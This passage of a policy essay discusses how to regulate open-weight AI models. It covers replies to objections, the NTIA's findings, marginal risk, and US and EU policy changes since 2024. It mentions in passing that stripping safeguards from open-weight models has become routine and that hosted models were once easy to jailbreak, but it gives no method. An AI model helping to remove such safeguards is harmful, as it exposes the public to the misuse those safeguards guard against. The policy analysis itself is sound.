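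Later evidence has partly supported this caution. The laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, and a year after the NTIA's report there had still been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights.

### Replies

Much of this case is about restricting release, but several of the proposals would not restrict it. The small firm in the example could keep its open-weight model, its privacy and its business, and spend an afternoon checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Filters on Hugging Face's own computers would not affect models that people run on their laptops, and DNA screening does not involve models.

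The argument about borders is a strong objection to bans on publishing but a weaker one to duties on sellers and platforms. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, and American courts can reach companies that do business in the United States. A determined individual will still get hold of a model with its safeguards removed, but most people, as Woodward argued, would not go to the trouble.

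The critics are right about the cost of worst-case tests for small models. Letting weak models rely on tests of stronger ones would address most of this objection. The research argument also seems right, within limits. It is a reason to place duties on commercial sale and public hosting rather than on publication.

The NTIA found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the ability to act. The executive order behind the study concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so it was not mainly about the small models that people modify most.

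### What has changed since 2024

Open-weight models have moved much closer to dangerous levels of cybersecurity capability, and the best are now only months behind closed models in this area. Removing safeguards has also become routine.

The marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond what a misuser could do without them, has also changed. In 2024, a misuser could often jailbreak a hosted model easily, so open weights added little risk. The leading American companies now monitor their hosted models better and restrict the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users, so an open-weight model of the same capability adds more risk than it did then. This applies most to the strongest open-weight models. For a small model with little knowledge of weapons or hacking, the marginal risk has hardly changed.

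The evidence is still limited for biology, but it is now much more direct for sexual images, and the EU has acted on that evidence without waiting for models to reach any capability threshold.

American policy has moved towards open release. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the NTIA's study, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish open-weight models. CAISI measures the capabilities of open-weight models, but it did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.
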